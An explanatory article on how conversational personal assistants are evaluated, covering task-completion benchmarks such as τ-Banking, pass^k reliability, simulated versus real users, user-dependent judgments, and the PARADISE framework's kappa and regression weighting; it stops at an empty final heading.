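# Evaluating conversational personal assistants: task measures, and qualities that depend on the user

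## What is being evaluated, and the two kinds of measure

A conversational personal assistant is software that talks with a user, in speech or text, and carries out tasks for them. Apple's Siri appeared on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon announced Alexa in 2014. Both set timers, play music, report the weather and control household devices. Newer assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce fluent replies from very large amounts of text. These assistants also take on longer tasks, such as planning a trip.

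An evaluator can collect two kinds of evidence about how good a conversational personal assistant is. Task measures are quantities that the evaluator can compute the same way for every user, such as whether the assistant booked the flight, how many seconds it took, and how many turns of conversation the user needed. Qualitative features are properties that someone has to judge, such as naturalness or helpfulness. At least sometimes, the judgment depends on who is asked, as when users disagree about whether an assistant was pleasant to deal with.

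In the short workshop paper *Perspectives for Evaluating Conversational AI*, Jadeja and Varia (2017) treat this difficulty as central. They distinguish chatbots, which converse and supply information, from assistants, which also perform tasks. They add that chatbots follow fixed rules while assistants learn from use, but this is out of date, since today's chatbots are language models and many of them also perform tasks. The distinction by function still matters because software that only talks produces no calendar entry or plane ticket for an evaluator to check. The evaluator can check its facts but must otherwise rely mostly on judgment.

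They model a good assistant on a good human secretary, who knows the boss's habits, including whether they prefer tea or coffee, keeps files in order, protects confidences, understands how the business works, drafts a sensible schedule and gives useful advice in a crisis. An outsider could check the schedule for clashes, but only the boss can say whether the advice was useful.

### Four perspectives and their drawbacks

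A company that runs an assistant for profit can adapt the business figures it already keeps, such as how often users come back. Many assistants are not run for profit, and Jadeja and Varia wanted a general way to devise measures for any assistant. They proposed four perspectives, each with a drawback.

Jadeja and Varia think user experience is the most important thing to evaluate. The evaluator asks people to do a set of tasks with the assistant and then without it, perhaps with a human helper instead, and compares the results. Such a study can measure both usability and user satisfaction, meaning how content people say they are. It takes a lot of time and money, and Jadeja and Varia do not think it is practical on a large scale.

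Information retrieval, the study of how to find documents and facts in large collections, provides many measures that are easy to collect, such as how accurate the information was and how quickly it came. But good scores on these measures don't guarantee a happy user. In Jadeja and Varia's example, a user wants to buy a wallet, and the assistant replies very quickly with links to the cheapest ones. The user is unhappy because they wanted a branded wallet with a good return policy. These measures also tend to assume that the user has made a query, whereas many assistants send unprompted notifications based on the user's location or the time of day. Jadeja and Varia think those notifications need their own measures.

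A stricter measure of accuracy would catch the failure in the wallet example by scoring the links against what the user really wanted. But the scorer would have to know what this user wanted, and the next person to type the same words may want the cheapest wallet on the market. Kiseleva and de Rijke (2017) make the point more generally in *Evaluating Personal Assistants on Mobile devices*. Evaluators of search systems traditionally used a gold standard, a set of answers that editorial judges had marked as correct. For a modern assistant, there may be no generally correct answer to put in the set, because the right one varies with the user's location and past preferences.

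The artificial intelligence perspective covers tests of human-likeness, like the Turing test. A developer whose system fails such a test learns nothing about what to fix. The linguistic perspective involves scoring replies against rules of good conversation, and applying those rules requires experts.

Jadeja and Varia end by recommending a hybrid of retrieval measures for quantitative evaluation and user studies for qualitative evaluation. They also conclude that "most of the qualitative features are user dependent", and that universal measures for such features are therefore among the field's biggest challenges. They report no experiment, so "most" is a conjecture. Here, a quality is user-dependent if the correct score for the same response can differ from one user to another.

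Later evidence suggests that people agree much more on some qualitative features than on others. In *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled each reply of a Korean-language in-car assistant. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the reply kept to one particular level of politeness, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect) of 0.95. Kappa was 0.33 for whether the assistant asked for clarification when it should have, and a related coefficient was only 0.27 for conciseness. The raters took no part in the conversations, so the figures do not directly show how far real drivers would differ. They do show that knowing a feature is qualitative is not enough to predict whether people will agree on it. Politeness in Korean, for example, depends largely on verb endings, which a careful reader can check.

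### Grice's maxims as a scoring scheme

The rules behind the linguistic perspective come from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, observed that talk is normally a cooperative effort, in which the participants recognize some common purpose and expect each other to contribute what that purpose requires at each stage. He sorted the more specific expectations into four groups of maxims:

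- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: try to say what is true, which rules out saying what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding ambiguity, being brief and being orderly.

The same expectations hold outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. Someone mixing a cake does not expect to be handed a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth might be welcome later.

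Grice wanted his maxims to help explain how people imply things they do not say. Jadeja and Varia (2017) propose scoring assistants by how closely they follow the maxims. *Evaluating Dialogs based on Grice's Maxims* (Jwalapuram, 2017) explored the same idea with a survey in which people judged chatbot dialogues by the maxims.

For the list of cheap wallets, Quality is easy to check because the prices are either right or wrong. Relation is harder, because the links are about wallets but may not be relevant to someone who cares about returns. Jadeja and Varia raise this problem when they ask who should decide whether a response is related to the topic. They answer that an expert should, which is why they doubt that the scheme would work at scale.

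The expert's job is also harder than they suggest. Grice's maxims ask for a contribution that is as informative as the purpose of the conversation requires and appropriate to its current stage, so a rater must work out what the user wanted before applying them. Grice wrote that "Be relevant" conceals questions he found exceedingly difficult, including what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation. He allowed that maxims can clash, as when a fully informative answer would need claims for which the speaker lacks evidence. He also remarked that people forgive long-windedness more readily than falsehood, but he did not say how much more, and a rater would need to know that to calculate a total score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists clashes and a lack of determinacy among the standing problems for theories of this type. Those objections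 concern the explanation of implied meaning, but they also apply to scoring with the maxims.

An LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person, makes the scheme cheaper to apply but does not settle which scores are right. Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, had a small model from 2024 label whether replies to questions from Reddit, a discussion site, followed each maxim. Two people then checked the labels on 150 replies. They accepted 94% and 92% of the labels for Quality, but only 51% and 73% of those for Relation. A stronger judge might well do better, but on at least a fifth of the replies, one person accepted a Relation label that the other rejected.

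### Usability, and the users it refers to

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, defines usability as the extent to which "specified users" can use a system, product or service to reach "specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". ISO confirmed the standard in 2023, so the wording is current.

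The standard defines effectiveness as the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the resources used, typically time, effort, money and materials, in relation to the results. Satisfaction is the extent to which a user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

ISO defines usability for specified users, goals and contexts of use, and states that usability in this sense is not an attribute of a product. An assistant therefore has no usability score of its own. Under the same definition, it has one score for commuters who ask for directions while driving and perhaps a quite different one for office workers who dictate letters.

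Once the evaluator fixes the goal, effectiveness and efficiency can become task measures. If the goal is a branded wallet that the buyer can return, anybody can check whether the links lead to one and how long the search took. Satisfaction still does not become a task measure, because it depends on the user's own needs and expectations. According to the standard, anticipation can influence satisfaction with actual use, so two people who get identical service may differ in satisfaction because one expected more.

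### How a judgment can depend on the user

Suppose Ana and Ben each ask an assistant to find a wallet, and each gets the same ten links, sorted by price, within a second. Ana rates the reply 5 out of 5, and Ben rates it 2. The gap could have several different causes, and it matters to an evaluator which one it was.

They may have had different goals. If Ana wants something cheap to take travelling, and Ben is buying a present that the recipient might need to return, both scores are correct. The disagreement disappears once they state their goals, because an outsider could tell from the goals alone that the list suits Ana and fails Ben.

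Two users can also have the same goal but weigh the features of the reply differently. Suppose Ana and Ben both want a wallet for daily use, and agree that the assistant's list deserves 5 for price and 1 for return policies. If Ana gives price a weight of 0.8 and returns 0.2, her overall score is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Ben reverses the weights and gets 1.8, and neither has made a mistake. When such weights last from one occasion to the next, they amount to a person's taste. Taste is the clearest case of a user-dependent quality, because no further fact about the wallets would bring the two scores together.

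Expertise can make one user's score better informed than another's, but it can also change what a user needs, and so which score is correct for them. If Ben used to work in a leather shop and can see that three of the wallets are counterfeit, his low score is better informed than Ana's, and she would lower hers if he told her. A line explaining the difference between two kinds of leather, however, would help Ana and waste Ben's time, so the correct score differs between them. ISO lists skills, abilities and prior experiences among the things that shape a user's experience of a system, along with the system's design.

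Ben might also like the list moderately well but score harshly. Some people give a 5 to any reply that works, while others reserve it for the best they have ever seen. Such differences in scoring habits don't reflect the quality of the reply. They may partly explain the low agreement on conciseness in the in-car study, where raters used a three-point scale. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the raters had different thresholds for how much information a spoken reply should contain. We can't tell from the scores alone whether they disagreed about the replies or about what deserves a 3.

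Finally, Ben may have been in a bad mood or in a car. Kiseleva and de Rijke describe a user who is satisfied in a hotel lobby with fast wifi but totally frustrated by a similar experience while driving with a slow connection. Taste cannot explain the difference, because the user is the same. Driving is part of what the standard calls the context of use, and an evaluator can record it and treat ten links as a poor answer for drivers in general. A passing mood is harder to record and mostly adds noise.

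Some disagreement is unrelated to users. In the first round of labelling for the in-car study, Jeong and colleagues found disagreement on 696 of 1,908 items and traced it mainly to ambiguous definitions of the features. They dropped the affected items and ran a second round with clearer guidelines.

### Turning judgments into numbers

With a rating scale, a person gives each response one of a few ordered scores, often 1 to 5. Rating is quick, and it shows whether the person thought a response was good or bad, as well as whether they thought it was better than another. However, one person's 4 may not mean the same as another's.

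Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1, where one falls in a straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to 1, where both rise together in a straight line. Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same fifty replies, and Ben's score is always one point below Ana's. Their correlation is 1, although they never give the same score. A constant difference in severity therefore does not affect correlation, which can be useful or misleading depending on the purpose.

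The share of variance explained is the proportion of the spread in one set of numbers that another set can account for. The variance of satisfaction ratings, for example, is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. Suppose an evaluator predicts each rating from the time the task took. If the average squared error of the predictions is a quarter smaller than the original variance, time taken explains 25% of it. For a straight-line prediction from a single quantity, this share is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained. The rest could come from taste, mood, rating habits or something nobody measured.

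In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses and says which is better. Ben's severity no longer matters, since someone who never gives a 5 can still choose. But the choice doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both were useless. Jeong and colleagues name Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, two general tests of language models, as examples that rely on such comparisons.

The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that a response or assistant wins. To rank many assistants, evaluators can fit a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the comparisons to give each assistant a strength score. Both measures pool everyone's choices, so they can hide differences in taste. If fifty users with Ana's taste and fifty with Ben's compare the list of cheap wallets with a list of branded ones, each list wins half the time, which is also what we would expect if all hundred had chosen at random.

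## Testing whether the task was done, and at what cost

Under the ISO definition, an evaluator can measure effectiveness only after someone has specified the user's goal, so a success test starts with that goal. Suppose a user wants a dentist's appointment in their calendar for Tuesday at three. The evaluator writes down the entry that should exist afterwards, lets the conversation run, and compares the calendar with that entry. Nobody has to judge how the conversation went, and anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) says that checking the final state eliminates subjectivity in assessing the outcome.

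### Comparing the final state with the required one

The best-known tests of this kind are τ-bench ("tau-bench") and its successors, from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service assistants. In the original *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), assistants dealt with customers of a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Leading models now routinely complete more than 80% of them, according to *τ-knowledge*, Sierra's 2026 update on a harder test. The assistants in these tests work for a company rather than the customer, but an evaluator can test a personal assistant in the same way.

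The harder test is τ-Banking, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *τ-Knowledge*. It has 97 tasks set in an invented bank, and each one runs as follows:

1. The task's author writes down the customer's goal, the bank's database at the start, and the database that a correct assistant would leave behind.
2. A language model plays the customer and opens the conversation.
3. The assistant talks to the customer and searches 698 documents about the bank's products and rules. It can change the database only by calling tools, which are small programs that do things like freeze a card or open a dispute. It begins with 14 tools, and the documents mention 51 more that it has to find.
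4. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the target. The assistant passes only if the final state is correct.

The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise their credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the assistant must request the increase first. Many assistants handled the requests in the order the customer gave them and failed, no matter how well they explained themselves.

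Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked every target and worked through at least one correct solution to each task by hand. A wrong target makes a correct assistant fail. Sierra corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks when it released *τ³-Bench*, which combined the banking tasks with a test of voice assistants.

In March 2026 the best model on τ-Banking, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents each task needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so the models were failing both to find the bank's rules and to apply them. Sierra later measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max was in first place with 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a results page from an independent testing company, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3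 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third place is less than one of the benchmark's 97 tasks.

The scoring rule can matter more than such gaps. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced τ-Banking in its overall index with AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work across several applications. It gives partial credit for each objective the assistant completes, but no credit if the assistant breaks a safety rule. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule, but it completed every objective in only 41.6% of the tasks. A user who asked for a flight and a hotel but got only the flight might consider that either a partial success or a failure.

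A final state also shows little about how the assistant got there. An assistant might read out another customer's address and still leave the database correct, so some tests check more than the final state. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) compares benchmarks, including ToolSandbox, which checks intermediate milestones and forbidden events, and AppWorld, which checks for unintended changes.

### Repeating the test

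Language models vary from run to run, so an assistant that booked the right flight today may book the wrong one tomorrow from the same request. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds in all of k independent runs of a task. If it succeeds in any one run with probability p, then

pass^k = p × p × … × p = p^k

An assistant with an 80% chance of success on each independent run succeeds on four runs in a row only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), and on eight in a row only 17% of the time.

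This calculation is correct only if every task is equally hard for the assistant. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on half of the tasks and 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is still 80%, but its average pass^4 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴, or 56%. An assistant with an average of 80% can have a pass^4 from 41%, if all tasks are equally hard, to 80%, if it always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

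GPT-5.5 averaged 37.4% on τ-Banking. If it had that chance of passing every task, it would pass four runs in a row only 2% of the time, but Sierra measured 20.6%. The model must therefore be fairly dependable on some tasks and almost always fail others. How reliable a customer finds the assistant will depend on which tasks they need done, even though its average score is the same for everyone.

### Turns, time and misheard words

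Two assistants can complete the same tasks but require very different amounts of time and effort from the user. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Fellows, Ihshaish and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier work, lists the number of turns, the length of the conversation and the word error rate among the usual cost measures. The word error rate is the number of words that a speech recognizer gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the user said. If a user says "move my call to four thirty" and the recognizer produces "move my call to four thirteen", the rate is one in six, or 17%. The measure counts every word equally, so mishearing "my" as "the", which would do no harm, would give the same rate.

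Models with similar success rates can take very different amounts of time. With the same method of searching the bank's documents, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of the τ-Banking tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7%, but GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some of that difference may come from the companies' servers, so elapsed time depends on how the service was running that day as well as on the model.

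An extra turn can sometimes help an assistant complete a task. Shi and colleagues attribute about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. In one task, the customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, and many assistants assumed the customer meant credit cards. A clarifying question would have added a turn but might have let them complete the task. It therefore makes sense to compare turn counts only among successful conversations. How much users mind an extra turn is a separate question, which researchers can try to answer from satisfaction ratings using a framework called PARADISE.

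Voice assistants completed fewer tasks than a text model in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which used 278 shop, airline and telephone-company tasks. The text model, GPT-5, completed 85% of them. Voice assistants from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31–51% with clear American speech and no interruptions, and 26–38% with background noise, varied accents and callers who interrupted. They often failed at the first step because they misheard a name or email address and could not find the customer's account.

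Ray and colleagues also measured latency (the delay before the assistant answers), how often the assistant failed to respond, how often it interrupted, and whether it correctly ignored coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people. OpenAI's assistant was the quickest, at 0.90 seconds, and always responded, but it scored only 6% for ignoring what it should. xAI's completed slightly more tasks than the others and interrupted the most. All three assistants date from between December 2025 and February 2026, so their scores are likely to have changed. Anyone who wants a single ranking from such results has to decide how many interruptions a completed task is worth, and callers may well disagree.

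### Simulated users

To repeat 97 tasks four times with human users, an evaluator has to recruit participants and pay for 388 conversations, then do the same for the next version of the assistant. A simulated user, usually a language model instructed to play a customer, makes this cheap. In τ-Banking, the task's author also writes rules for what the customer does at important moments, and the language model generates the rest. For example, if the assistant freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket.

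The simulated customer can make mistakes, such as inventing a date of birth that the bank doesn't have on file. Two people with customer service experience read 194 of the τ-Banking conversations and found only 4 in which the customer made an error that could have prevented a correct assistant from succeeding. This review doesn't show whether real customers talk like the simulated ones.

### How LifeSim builds a user

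Each customer in τ-Banking exists for only one conversation, whereas a personal assistant deals with the same person for months, and much of what that person wants goes unsaid. Duan, Huang and Wei (2026) built *LifeSim* to test assistants on these unstated needs. It first generates a period of the user's life and then derives the conversations from it.

LifeSim gives each simulated user a profile of demographic facts, personality traits and lasting preferences, drawn from a pool of a million profiles based on Twitter accounts. It then matches the profile with one of 3,374 real records of people's movements, so that the user is in plausible places at plausible times. At each stop, a random draw determines whether an event occurs that could make the user want help. The chance rises with the time since the last such event.

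When something does happen, LifeSim works out a request with the belief–desire–intention model, an account of practical reasoning that comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. The user's beliefs are the profile plus a language model's guesses about what is going on, given the time, place and weather. The desires are nine candidate requests from a large pool. LifeSim ranks them by how well they fit the user's beliefs and surroundings, removes any that make no sense, and draws one as the intention. The candidate with rank rᵢ has probability

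P(Iᵢ) = e^(−rᵢ) / Σₖ e^(−rₖ)

where the sum runs over all the remaining candidates. If all nine remain, the best-fitting request has a 63% chance, the second 23% and the third 9%, so the user usually wants the obvious thing but not always.

Before each of the user's turns, LifeSim checks whether the assistant is repeating itself, which counts against the assistant. It then predicts the user's emotion, decides whether the user would continue the conversation, and writes the user's reply.

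The test built on this has 120 users with ten events each, or 1,200 scenarios. Each scenario contains an explicit intention, which the user states, and implicit ones, which follow from the user's profile or situation. For example, a user who dislikes crowds might ask for a restaurant near the office and also need it to be quiet. Three language models score whether the assistant recognized and fulfilled each kind of intention. They also score naturalness, coherence, how accurately the assistant inferred the user's profile, and how well its replies suited that profile.

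All fourteen models in the comparison did much worse at completing implicit intentions than explicit ones. GPT-5 scored 76.9 out of 100 for explicit intentions and 48.9 for implicit ones. The best score for implicit intentions was 58.2, from a version of DeepSeek-V3.2. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the score levels are out of date. In a second experiment, the assistants had to infer the user's unstated wishes from earlier conversations. As the history grew longer, scores fell for implicit intentions but stayed stable for explicit ones.

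LifeSim can score unstated wishes because it specifies them before the conversation begins. This gives an evaluator a known goal even where the right answer depends on the user, but nobody has such a record for a real person. How useful the scores are therefore depends on whether the invented wishes and behaviour resemble real ones. Three annotators rated conversations from 30 scenarios for naturalness and for consistency with the user's profile, intention and situation, and the average scores were between 91 and 97 out of 100. These ratings show that the conversations look plausible to a reader, but Duan and colleagues did not compare them with real people's conversations in the same situations.

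### Simulated users compared with real ones

Two studies from 2026 did make that comparison, both with τ-bench tasks. The larger is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 people played the customer in the 165 original shop and airline tasks, three per task, and 31 language models played the same customers. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some.

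The simulated customers were easier to serve. They tended to supply their order numbers and personal details at once, while people gave them gradually. They were also more polite and less terse. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its turns were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. People were more likely to tell the assistant it was being ridiculous. By contrast, four models specially trained to imitate users lowered the assistant's success rate below its rate with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the task instructions. In a small trial, they instructed a simulator to behave more like the people in the study. Some features became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

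Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulator affects the success rate. They kept GPT-4o as the assistant and changed only the model that played the customer, and the success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could therefore raise the score by nearly nine percentage points by changing the simulator, without improving the assistant.

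They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the shop tasks. They had chosen three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the assistant never completed in five runs with a simulated user to tasks it completed every time, so the average success rate with simulated users was 50% by design. The average with people in the United States was fairly close, at 45.2%, but the differences at individual levels were larger and went in both directions. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks that had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those that had succeeded in three runs out of five. Some of this would happen even with perfect simulators, because five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a one in six chance of failing all five runs.

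Small samples of that kind cannot explain the differences between groups, because all the groups drew their tasks from the same set. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of the tasks attempted by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those attempted by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was wider among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

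The required final state was the same for everybody in this study, so what counted as success did not depend on the user. The success rate still depends on the user, because different users say different things and get different responses. Even with one criterion for everyone, an evaluator has to report whose conversations produced the result.

Both studies probably make real users look somewhat worse than they are. Participants acted out written instructions and failed the test if they overlooked half of one, whereas a real customer is less likely to forget what they came for. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and traced 62% of the failures to the user, compared with 40% in a matching set of simulated conversations. Real customers would presumably have avoided some of the human participants' errors.

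### An assistant alone and an assistant in use

A medical trial shows how large the gap between an assistant's knowledge and a user's result can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each person read a description of an illness as if it were their own. They then had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each of the ten cases, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

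| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a model chose the right course of action about as often as people without one, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without a model.

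The transcripts show why the models' knowledge didn't reach the users' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because they had less information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details. Many users then failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

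Neither of the cheaper tests, medical licensing exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these results. The models did well on exam questions about the same conditions, even in cases where fewer than 20% of users gave the right answer. Simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given case was unrelated to how well people did.

Bean and colleagues collected the conversations in the autumn of 2024, and today's models are much stronger. A newer model might ask better questions and so get the details users leave out, but a higher exam score would not show this. The participants were also not ill, and a person in pain may describe it more fully, or less clearly, than someone reading about it.

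Some users gain a great deal from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical training may help people give a model the relevant facts and recognize a good answer. But the two trials also used different cases and tasks, so comparing them cannot show that training made the difference.

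### What a success test assumes about the goal

In all of these tests, someone wrote down the right outcome before the conversation began. Outside a test, the evaluator often doesn't know what the user wanted, and a user who ends a conversation may have finished or given up. Fellows and colleagues point out that users can have several goals at once and can change them in response to what the system does. Someone who sets out to book a Friday flight and sees that Saturday costs half as much may end up with a booking that meets their new goal but not the original one.

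A success test also treats the same outcome as a success for everyone who makes the request. That was wrong for the wallet buyers, and users' own judgments suggest that the problem is not rare. Zhou and colleagues asked participants after each conversation whether the assistant had succeeded. Participants rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check as successes, and 33% of those that passed it as failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in that version of the tasks, and some participants may not have noticed a mistake in their booking. But the check also passes an assistant that correctly refuses a request because the company's policy forbids it, which is what the company wants but not what the customer wanted.

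Deciding whose goal counts is even harder when several people share an assistant. According to *μ-Bench* (2026), existing tests of voice assistants are built around one main user and treat any other voice as a distraction. *μ-Bench* instead tests assistants on groups whose members have private goals and different permissions. If one person in a car asks for the quickest route and another wants to stop for lunch, the evaluator must choose between them before writing down the required final state.

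## Linking measured performance to user satisfaction

An evaluator who knows how often an assistant succeeds and how many turns it takes still has to decide how many extra turns a completed task is worth. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed basing this decision on users' satisfaction ratings. The evaluator measures task success separately from measures such as the number of turns, asks users how satisfied they were, and calculates how much weight each measure needs to predict their ratings. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2019) still described PARADISE as the best-known framework for evaluating systems that carry out tasks.

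Walker and colleagues started from an earlier comparison of two spoken train-timetable systems. Agent A repeated what it had heard and asked the caller to confirm it. Agent B included what it had heard in its next question and relied on the caller to correct any mistake. For example, it might ask what time the caller wanted to leave Merano, and a caller who had said Torino would have to object. Agent A succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long. The researchers who compared them could not tell whether Agent A's success or Agent B's speed mattered more.

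### Scoring the task with kappa

The evaluator first makes a table of the information that the caller and the system have to exchange, listing each attribute and its possible values. Walker and colleagues illustrated this with a simplified timetable. All the figures in their example are hypothetical, although the error rates are loosely based on the two real systems.

| Attribute | Possible values | Correct value in the sample task |
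|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | Milano |
| Part of day | morning, evening | evening |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | 8 pm |

The caller supplies the first three values and the system supplies the departure time. After the conversation, the evaluator checks the values they exchanged against the correct ones. The table doesn't specify how the system asks its questions, so the same table works for both agents.

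In the hypothetical test, each agent handles 100 conversations, which makes 400 values. Agent A gets 318 of them right (0.795) and Agent B gets 236 right (0.59). Some of these could be luck, since a system that guessed between morning and evening would be right half the time. Walker and colleagues therefore used kappa, which here measures agreement between the exchanged values and the correct ones:

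κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. The top of the fraction is the system's improvement on chance, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. The evaluator estimates P(E) from how often each value occurs among the correct answers:

P(E) = Σᵢ (tᵢ / T)²

Here tᵢ is the number of times value i is correct, and T is the total, 400. P(E) is how often someone would be right if they guessed each value as often as it occurs. Both agents faced the same tasks, so P(E) is 0.079 for both.

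- Agent A: κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
- Agent B: κ = (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

The correction makes easy and hard questions comparable. Agent A gets the part of day right 85 times in 100 and the departure city 78 times, but chance agreement is 0.5 for the part of day and 0.265 for the city, so kappa is 0.70 for both. Kappa is also about 0.70 for each of the other two attributes, which makes the overall figure of 0.777 slightly too high. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because pooling all the attributes lowers the estimate of chance agreement. The pooled estimate includes guesses that no sensible system would make, such as answering "Milano" to a question about the time.

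Kappa gives partial credit for getting three values out of four right, unlike the all-or-nothing database check in τ-bench. But kappa scores all correct answers equally, so, as Walker and colleagues point out, a system gets no extra credit for suggesting an express train when a slow one would also match the request.

### Letting users' ratings set the weights

If the system mishears a city and the caller corrects it, kappa is unaffected, but the correction takes time, which PARADISE counts as a cost. A cost can be anything the evaluator wants less of, such as turns, seconds or mistakes. In the sample conversations both agents find the right train, but Agent A needs 23 utterances and Agent B needs 10. Walker and colleagues also counted repairs, the utterances spent on correcting a misunderstanding. Repairs take up 10 utterances in Agent A's conversation but only half an utterance in Agent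 B's, because the caller corrects the city and gives the part of day in the same sentence.

Kappa cannot exceed 1, while a conversation may run to 75 utterances, so the evaluator has to put the measures on a common scale before adding them up. PARADISE uses the z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

N(x) = (x − x̄) / σ

In the hypothetical data, the average conversation has 38.6 utterances and the standard deviation is 18.9. A conversation with 23 utterances therefore scores (23 − 38.6) / 18.9 = −0.83. The overall score is then

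Performance = α N(κ) − Σᵢ wᵢ N(cᵢ)

where α is the weight on success and each wᵢ is the weight on one cost, cᵢ. The evaluator finds the weights by multiple linear regression, a calculation that picks the weights whose predictions come closest to the users' satisfaction ratings. Walker and colleagues made up ratings from 1 to 6 for sixteen users, eight per agent, and obtained

Performance = 0.40 N(κ) − 0.78 N(repairs)

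This formula explains 92% of the variance in the invented ratings. The number of utterances dropped out because it was closely correlated with the number of repairs (0.91) and so added little.

Among these sixteen users, Agent A's average kappa is 0.24 standard deviations above the mean, but its repairs are 0.69 above the mean. Its score is therefore 0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44. Agent B scores higher, at +0.44, even though it succeeds less often. The difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p < 0.07), and Walker and colleagues call it only a trend.

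The same weights can score part of a conversation. In the exchanges where each agent corrects a wrong departure city, Agent B scores 0.45 and Agent A scores −0.28, so a developer might adopt Agent B's way of correcting mistakes and change nothing else. This assumes that what satisfies users over a whole conversation also matters within its parts, an assumption Walker and colleagues say still needs testing.

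Such weights are easy to misread because they depend on how much each measure varied in the test, as well as on how much users care about it. If every assistant in a test completed every task, task success would get no weight, even though the same users would be angry if an assistant booked the wrong train.

### The TOOT experiment

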